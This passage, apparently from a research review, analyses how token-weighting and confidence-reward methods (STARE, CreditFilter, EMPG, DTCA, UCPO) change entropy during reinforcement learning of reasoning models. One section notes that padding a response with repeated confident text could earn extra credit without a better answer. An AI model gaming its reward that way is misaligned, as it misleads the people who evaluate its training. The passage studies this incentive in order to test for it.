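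On mathematics, the Llama model trained with UCPO was correct on 28.5% of the questions it answered, compared with 20.1% with ordinary GRPO. Its F1 score, which also penalises unnecessary abstention, rose from 20.1 to 22.7. On general questions, accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 49.3% to 58.6%, but F1 fell from 49.3 to 43.1 because the model answered fewer of them. Without the adjustable factor, about 80% of responses were uncertain. The incentive therefore needs continuous correction, and the target share doesn't ensure that the model abstains on the right questions.

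### What carries over to token weights

In the code study, confidence rewards reduced entropy by 80 to 90% within 100 steps, even though no gradient flows through a reward. A weighting rule with a strong enough self-referential term could have a similar effect, even with a stop-gradient.

Most weighting rules have no term that strong. Even EMPG's bonus, at its smaller setting, differs by only 0.032 between the most and least confident next steps. With a confidence reward under GRPO, the corresponding difference in the group of eight evenly spaced scores is 3.06, almost a hundred times as large.

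A verified reward also penalizes the same shortcuts. A short guess, a refusal or a page of repeated text gets a negative advantage if its answer is wrong and others in the group are right, and a positive token weight can't make that advantage positive. This may be why responses stayed long and entropy stayed high under GRPO in the code study. But that GRPO control used uniform credit, so it doesn't show that entropy weights are harmless.

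The failures suggest where to look for incentives in methods that keep the answer check. Repeated text raises average confidence, and it could also change weights based on entropy rank. For example, CreditFilter gives a weight of 0.50 to a token that ranks 20th out of 200 in a correct response. Adding 200 confident tokens moves it to 20th out of 400 and raises its weight to 0.71, although the answer is no better. Researchers could test for this by comparing repetition in correct responses under CreditFilter and under its random-rank control.

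## Records of how uncertainty moves during training

A confidence reward lowers entropy because it favours certainty. But entropy also changes a lot when the reward comes from checking the answer and every token gets the same credit. To interpret a record of entropy under a weighting rule, we first need to know how entropy changes in ordinary training.

### How one update changes entropy

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, derived a first-order law for this. If a small update changes the logit of each token a by Δz(a), the entropy at that prefix changes by approximately

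−Cov(log π(a), Δz(a))

where the covariance weights each token by its probability. Raising the logits of tokens that were already likely makes the covariance positive, so entropy falls. Raising the logits of unlikely tokens makes it negative, so entropy rises.

In the earlier example with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the average update changed the logits by +0.10, −0.06 and −0.04 when the first token was the best. The covariance is about 0.025, so the law predicts that entropy falls from 1.030 to 1.005 nats, close to the exact result of 1.002. If the third token is the best, the covariance is about −0.013 and entropy rises by about 0.013 nats.

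Luo, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *STARE*, work out the effect of a single sampled token. Per unit of step size, entropy changes by

−A × [p(log p + H) − S]

where p is the token's probability and S is the average of p(log p + H) over the policy's possible choices. The table gives the result for the same three tokens.

| Probability of the sampled token | Change in entropy if A = +1 | Change in entropy if A = −1 |
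|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.12 | +0.12 |
| 0.3 | +0.10 | −0.10 |
| 0.2 | +0.16 | −0.16 |

Penalising a likely token therefore raises entropy, and penalising an unlikely one lowers it. Luo and colleagues also prove that each column averages zero over the tokens the policy might sample. This weakens their explanation of entropy collapse, which is that the policy reinforces likely tokens more often because it samples them more often. Sampling frequency alone has no first-order effect on entropy, because the larger effects of rarer tokens cancel it exactly. Entropy falls only if the likely tokens are also the better ones. Cui and colleagues found that the covariance stayed mostly positive throughout training, and they interpret its high early values as a sign that the policy's confidence is well calibrated.

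They also recorded entropy while training 11 base models from four families, without an entropy bonus or any other control on entropy. On average, 73% of the fall in entropy came in the first 200 of 2,400 steps and 94% in the first 800. A steep early fall is therefore normal even without a self-referential incentive.

Yu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, checked the law on two Qwen2.5 models and six training methods. Excluding failed training, the law gave the correct direction of entropy change between neighbouring checkpoints in 95.5% of cases. The calculation starts from the change in logits, so this result confirms that the first-order approximation works over these intervals but doesn't explain why the logits changed.

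In their results, wrong responses also had higher token entropy than correct ones at all 12 reported endpoints, so a batch's average entropy can fall just because more responses are correct. Suppose correct responses average 0.4 nats and wrong ones 0.8. If the pass rate rises from 25% to 75%, the batch average falls from 0.7 to 0.5 nats, even though the average for each kind of response hasn't changed.

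### Collapse and recovery in STARE

STARE is also a weighting rule. Its default version multiplies the advantage by W = 1.1 for the 10% most surprising tokens in correct responses, but only while the batch's average entropy is below 0.3 nats. Let Λ be the rate at which an unweighted update would lower entropy, and Γ the rate at which the surprising tokens in correct responses raise it. The weight turns the fall into a rise once it exceeds

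1 + Λ/Γ

If Λ is 2 and Γ is 50, the threshold is 1.04. Luo and colleagues argue that the threshold stays close to 1 for long responses and large batches, and that crossing it starts a feedback loop. When the weight is below the threshold, entropy falls and the policy samples surprising tokens less often, so Γ shrinks and the threshold rises. If Λ fell to 1 and Γ to 10, for example, the threshold would be 1.10, and a weight of 1.05 would no longer raise entropy. When the weight is above the threshold, the policy samples surprising tokens more often and the threshold falls.

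The collapsing loop requires Γ to shrink faster than Λ, but even then the fall in entropy doesn't have to speed up. Consider two tokens whose success rates differ by d, where the better one is already more likely. With a credit gap of 1, the average update lowers entropy by about 0.036d nats when the better token has a probability of 0.90, but by only about 0.0009d nats when it has a probability of 0.99. This fits the records of Cui and colleagues, in which most of the fall came early. The collapse is "self-reinforcing" only in the sense that a collapsed policy may be harder to rescue.

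The recovery loop involves a real incentive. STARE's weight depends on which token the policy samples, and it applies to successes but not to failures. Suppose a token has no effect on the answer and the pass rate is 1/4. If the token is surprising enough to get the weight, its average credit is

0.25 × 1.73 × 1.1 − 0.75 × 0.58 = 0.04

and otherwise it is zero. While the rule is active, training therefore favours surprising tokens at every prefix from which the policy can still succeed. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B with the entropy limit removed, a weight of 1.01 already slowed the fall in entropy, weights of 1.05 or more made entropy grow steadily, and weights of 2 or more made it diverge.

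### The claim that a bonus limits itself

Cheng and colleagues describe a feedback loop that weakens over time. By their account, the capped bonus strengthens updates at uncertain tokens, which makes the policy more certain and the next bonus smaller. In their training run, the bonus did shrink relative to the advantage. Entropy at step 2,000 was 0.17 nats with the bonus and 0.34 without it.

Their argument assumes a correct response and, implicitly, a token that was already likely. Reinforcing the 0.2 token in the earlier example raises entropy, so the next bonus at that prefix would be larger. If training keeps reinforcing it, the token eventually becomes the most likely one and entropy falls. The claim therefore holds in the long run where one continuation is clearly better, but not while the policy is still shifting towards a better, less likely continuation, or where the continuations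 are equally good and the average update has no direction.

The two papers' claims are compatible because they concern different quantities. Cheng and colleagues show that the bonus fades, which can happen while the policy collapses. Luo and colleagues show that entropy can keep rising, but they give extra weight only to surprising tokens. Cheng and colleagues base the bonus on entropy, which is the same whichever token follows a given prefix.

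Even the direction of the bonus's effect on entropy differs between experiments. In Yeo and colleagues' runs, the same bonus led to the highest entropy of the methods compared. In Cheng and colleagues' experiment, clipping had a larger effect than the bonus. Their baseline has a looser upper limit on how far an update can raise a token's probability, and tightening that limit lowered final entropy from 0.34 to 0.03 nats. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) isolates this effect with random rewards, which carry no information about the answer. It proves that, under certain conditions, the upper limit lowers entropy and the lower limit raises it.

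Cheng and colleagues also tested the older, differentiable entropy bonus, which explicitly rewards higher entropy. It raised entropy, with a sudden spike after step 1,500. But a spike doesn't show that a method contains such an incentive, since one also occurred under CreditFilter.

### What happened under CreditFilter

Zhao and colleagues plotted batch entropy for nine training runs on Qwen3-8B-Base. In all nine, entropy fell to about 0.1 nats within 25 steps. Under CreditFilter, it then rose again, stayed between 0.7 and 2.2 nats for 200 steps, spiked to 4.4 nats around step 290 and fell by step 307.

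The two runs with uniform credit differed as much from each other as either did from CreditFilter. GRPO's entropy collapsed, while DAPO's stayed above 3 nats after step 263. In these experiments the two methods differed only in their upper clipping limit (0.20 for GRPO and 0.28 for DAPO). Each method had only one run, so chance may explain some of the gap, but entropy can evidently recover and climb very high even when credit doesn't depend on uncertainty.

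In the reversed-rank run, entropy collapsed to 0.01 nats. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this run reinforced confident tokens until the policy stopped exploring. The law of entropy change doesn't fully support that explanation, because the run also penalised confident tokens in wrong responses, which raises entropy. The reversed weights were also small at uncertain positions, at most 0.1 for the most uncertain tokens, yet very few positions can have stayed uncertain if entropy averaged 0.01 nats. Shared parameters probably account for much of the collapse, since updates at confident positions can also change the policy at other positions.

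The entropy profile also changed shape. Zhao and colleagues measured its width, the share of a response's entropy ranking over which the fork probability halves. A narrow profile means that a few tokens hold most of the uncertainty.

| Training step | Width in correct responses | Width in wrong responses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.111 | 0.155 |
| 50 | 0.060 | 0.126 |
| 150 | 0.104 | 0.243 |
| 250 | 0.076 | 0.346 |
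| 300 | 0.053 | 0.327 |
| 400 | 0.054 | 0.341 |

The table omits step 350, where 28% of responses hit the length limit and were excluded from the measurement. By the end, the profile's width had halved in correct responses and more than doubled in wrong ones. A self-referential incentive would produce roughly this pattern, because ranking tokens within a response favours confident continuations when the response is going well and uncertain ones when it is going badly. But ordinary learning could also make correct solutions more routine, and hard problems could leave the policy uncertain through most of a failed attempt.

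A second version of the method, CreditFilter-D, gives some evidence that the incentive didn't cause the narrowing. It also ranks tokens within each response, but its profile for correct responses was wider at the end of training than at the start, at 0.13 to 0.18. If the ranking caused the narrowing, we would expect to see it in both runs. However, CreditFilter-D also adjusts its weights during training, which could account for the difference between the runs.

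### Entropy on text that stays the same

The average entropy of new responses can change because the policy becomes more or less certain at a given prefix, or because it writes different text. To separate these effects, Zhao and colleagues took three checkpoints from the CreditFilter run and one from the DAPO run, and trained each for five more steps, once with CreditFilter's token weights and once with uniform weights. They then measured how entropy had changed on responses that the starting checkpoint had written.

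| Starting checkpoint | Starting entropy | Change with token weights | Change with uniform weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| CreditFilter, step 250 | 1.90 | +0.017 | +0.077 |
| CreditFilter, step 275 | 3.24 | −0.085 | −0.016 |
| CreditFilter, step 300 | 3.25 | −0.102 | −0.232 |
| DAPO, step 300 | 4.10 | −0.219 | −0.248 |

At fixed prefixes, the token weights had no consistent effect on entropy. Compared with uniform credit, they gave lower entropy from two checkpoints and higher entropy from the other two.

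The average entropy of new text changed much more, rising from step 250 onward from 2.08 to 3.27 nats with token weights and from 2.07 to 2.58 with uniform weights. Nearly all of the rise with token weights therefore came from the policy writing different text. An incentive could contribute to this, because a weight based on later tokens rewards the policy for its choice of text. But token weights also moved the policy's probabilities 1.9 times as far from the starting point as uniform weights did, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, and a faster change in the same direction would look similar.

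### More credit, less entropy

In *DTCA*, Chen, Pan and colleagues (2026) recorded entropy separately for different parts of speech. They trained LLaDA-8B-Instruct, a diffusion language model that starts with a fully masked response and fills in tokens over several steps. Before training, they measured how much each newly filled token raised the model's confidence at the positions still masked. They averaged these gains by part of speech and converted the averages into fixed weights between 0.8 and 1.2.

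A second adjustment uses the model's current uncertainty to estimate how much each token's update will raise or lower entropy. It then scales the updates that lower entropy and those that raise it so that their total effects are equal in size. For example, if the updates that lower entropy add up to 3 and those that raise it add up to 1, the method multiplies the first group by 0.5 and the second by 1.5, so both add up to 1.5.

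This adjustment gave symbols more credit and auxiliary verbs less, yet late in training the entropy of symbols was below its early average and that of auxiliary verbs was above it. Chen and colleagues explain that credit sets only the strength of an update, and that the update's effect on entropy also depends on the advantage, the current distribution and the target token. The law of entropy change predicts the same thing. For instance, if most symbols are high-probability tokens in correct responses, giving them more credit lowers their entropy faster.

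Each curve compares the last 25 updates with the first 100. Chen and colleagues caution that the curves don't follow the same tokens before and after an update. The symbols in late responses may simply come from easier passages. The records disprove a simple rule that more credit means more uncertainty, but they don't show how the extra credit affected any particular token.

### Safeguards, and what they hide

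CreditFilter and STARE both respond to the batch's average entropy, CreditFilter at high values and STARE at low ones. CreditFilter gradually returns to uniform credit as entropy rises from 1.5 to 3.0 nats. Zhao and colleagues chose the upper limit after pilot runs that stayed above 3.0 nats ended with lower accuracy. In the main run, the token weights were fully active in 64% of steps and off in 8%. An adaptive version of STARE raises W by 0.01 after each step below the 0.3-nat target and lowers it by the same amount otherwise.

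CreditFilter-D tracks the changing profile by measuring its width in every batch, with each new estimate counting for 10% of a running average. Fixed widths can become a poor match for the profile. At step 400, a token 28% of the way down the ranking in a wrong response had, on the fitted curve, 57% of the top fork probability but only 25% of the top weight. Re-measuring corrects this but adds a feedback loop, because the weights are set from the profile and also change it. Re-measuring gives the policy almost no incentive to change any particular response, since each is one of about 2,000 in a batch and hardly affects the average.

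These controls make entropy records harder to interpret. With STARE's target in place, entropy stayed near 0.3 nats on Qwen2.5-Math-7B for all weights from 1.05 to 1.5. Without the target, the same weights made entropy grow. Entropy can therefore look flat even when the weights keep pushing it up, because the safeguard repeatedly interrupts the increase.

### Controls that could separate an incentive from a loop

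Averages can also hide an incentive that changes sign, like the one created by ranking tokens within a response. To distinguish an incentive from a feedback loop, an experiment has to break one link between uncertainty and credit without changing the others. The table lists four changes that could help.

| Change | What it removes | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffle the weights among the tokens | the link between uncertainty and credit | the same set of weight values |
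| Compute the weights with a frozen model | the effect of the policy's new probabilities on the weights | the effect of the policy's choice of text |
| Rank each token only against earlier ones | the effect of later text on a token's weight | the feedback loop |
| Measure entropy on fixed prefixes | changes in text from the measurement | changes in certainty at those prefixes |

Shuffling the weights removes both the loop and the incentive, so it can show whether uncertainty-based weights matter but not which mechanism is responsible. Zhao and colleagues shuffled the weights in their random-rank run to test accuracy. Their log of when the fallback was active also gives a rough record of entropy, which was above 1.5 nats in 58% of that run's steps, compared with 36% under CreditFilter. High entropy after the early collapse therefore doesn't depend on giving uncertain tokens more credit. *Revisiting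 Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) includes a similar control for Clip-Cov, a method from Cui and colleagues that drops the updates of some tokens with high covariance. The control drops updates for the same share of tokens, chosen at random from responses with positive advantages. The paper uses it to compare ways of controlling entropy, and Clip-Cov doesn't use uncertainty to assign credit.

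If the weights came from a frozen model, the policy could not change them by changing its own probabilities. Wang, Salzmann and colleagues compared frozen and unfrozen weights in supervised training, where freezing them removed the incentive to sharpen. None of the studies of entropy weights under a verified reward made this comparison. Even with frozen weights, the policy in those studies could still earn more credit by writing text that changes how the frozen model ranks its tokens.

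Ranking each token only against earlier ones would isolate that remaining incentive more directly. Each token's weight would then depend only on the prefix and the outcome, so the average update would contain no self-referential term, although uncertainty would still shape the updates. Zhao and colleagues mention such a ranking in their proofs but didn't train with it. The closest test is the surprisal version of EAPO, which adds an incentive and leaves the rest of the method unchanged. However, Yeo and colleagues didn't report its entropy on fixed prefixes.

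Fixed prefixes help only when combined with one of the other changes, because on their own they would miss an incentive that works through the choice of text. The five-step experiment by Zhao and colleagues included the right measurements for both, but it was designed to measure how far the policy moved, and it compared token weights only with uniform credit. None of these studies used the controls to distinguish an incentive from a feedback loop under a verified reward.

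An easy first test would be to measure the entropy profiles of the random-rank checkpoints. If their profiles also narrow in correct responses and widen in wrong ones, CreditFilter's ranking isn't needed to explain the pattern. If they don't, repeating the five-step experiment with shuffled weights and with ranks based only on earlier tokens would show whether the loop is enough to produce the pattern.
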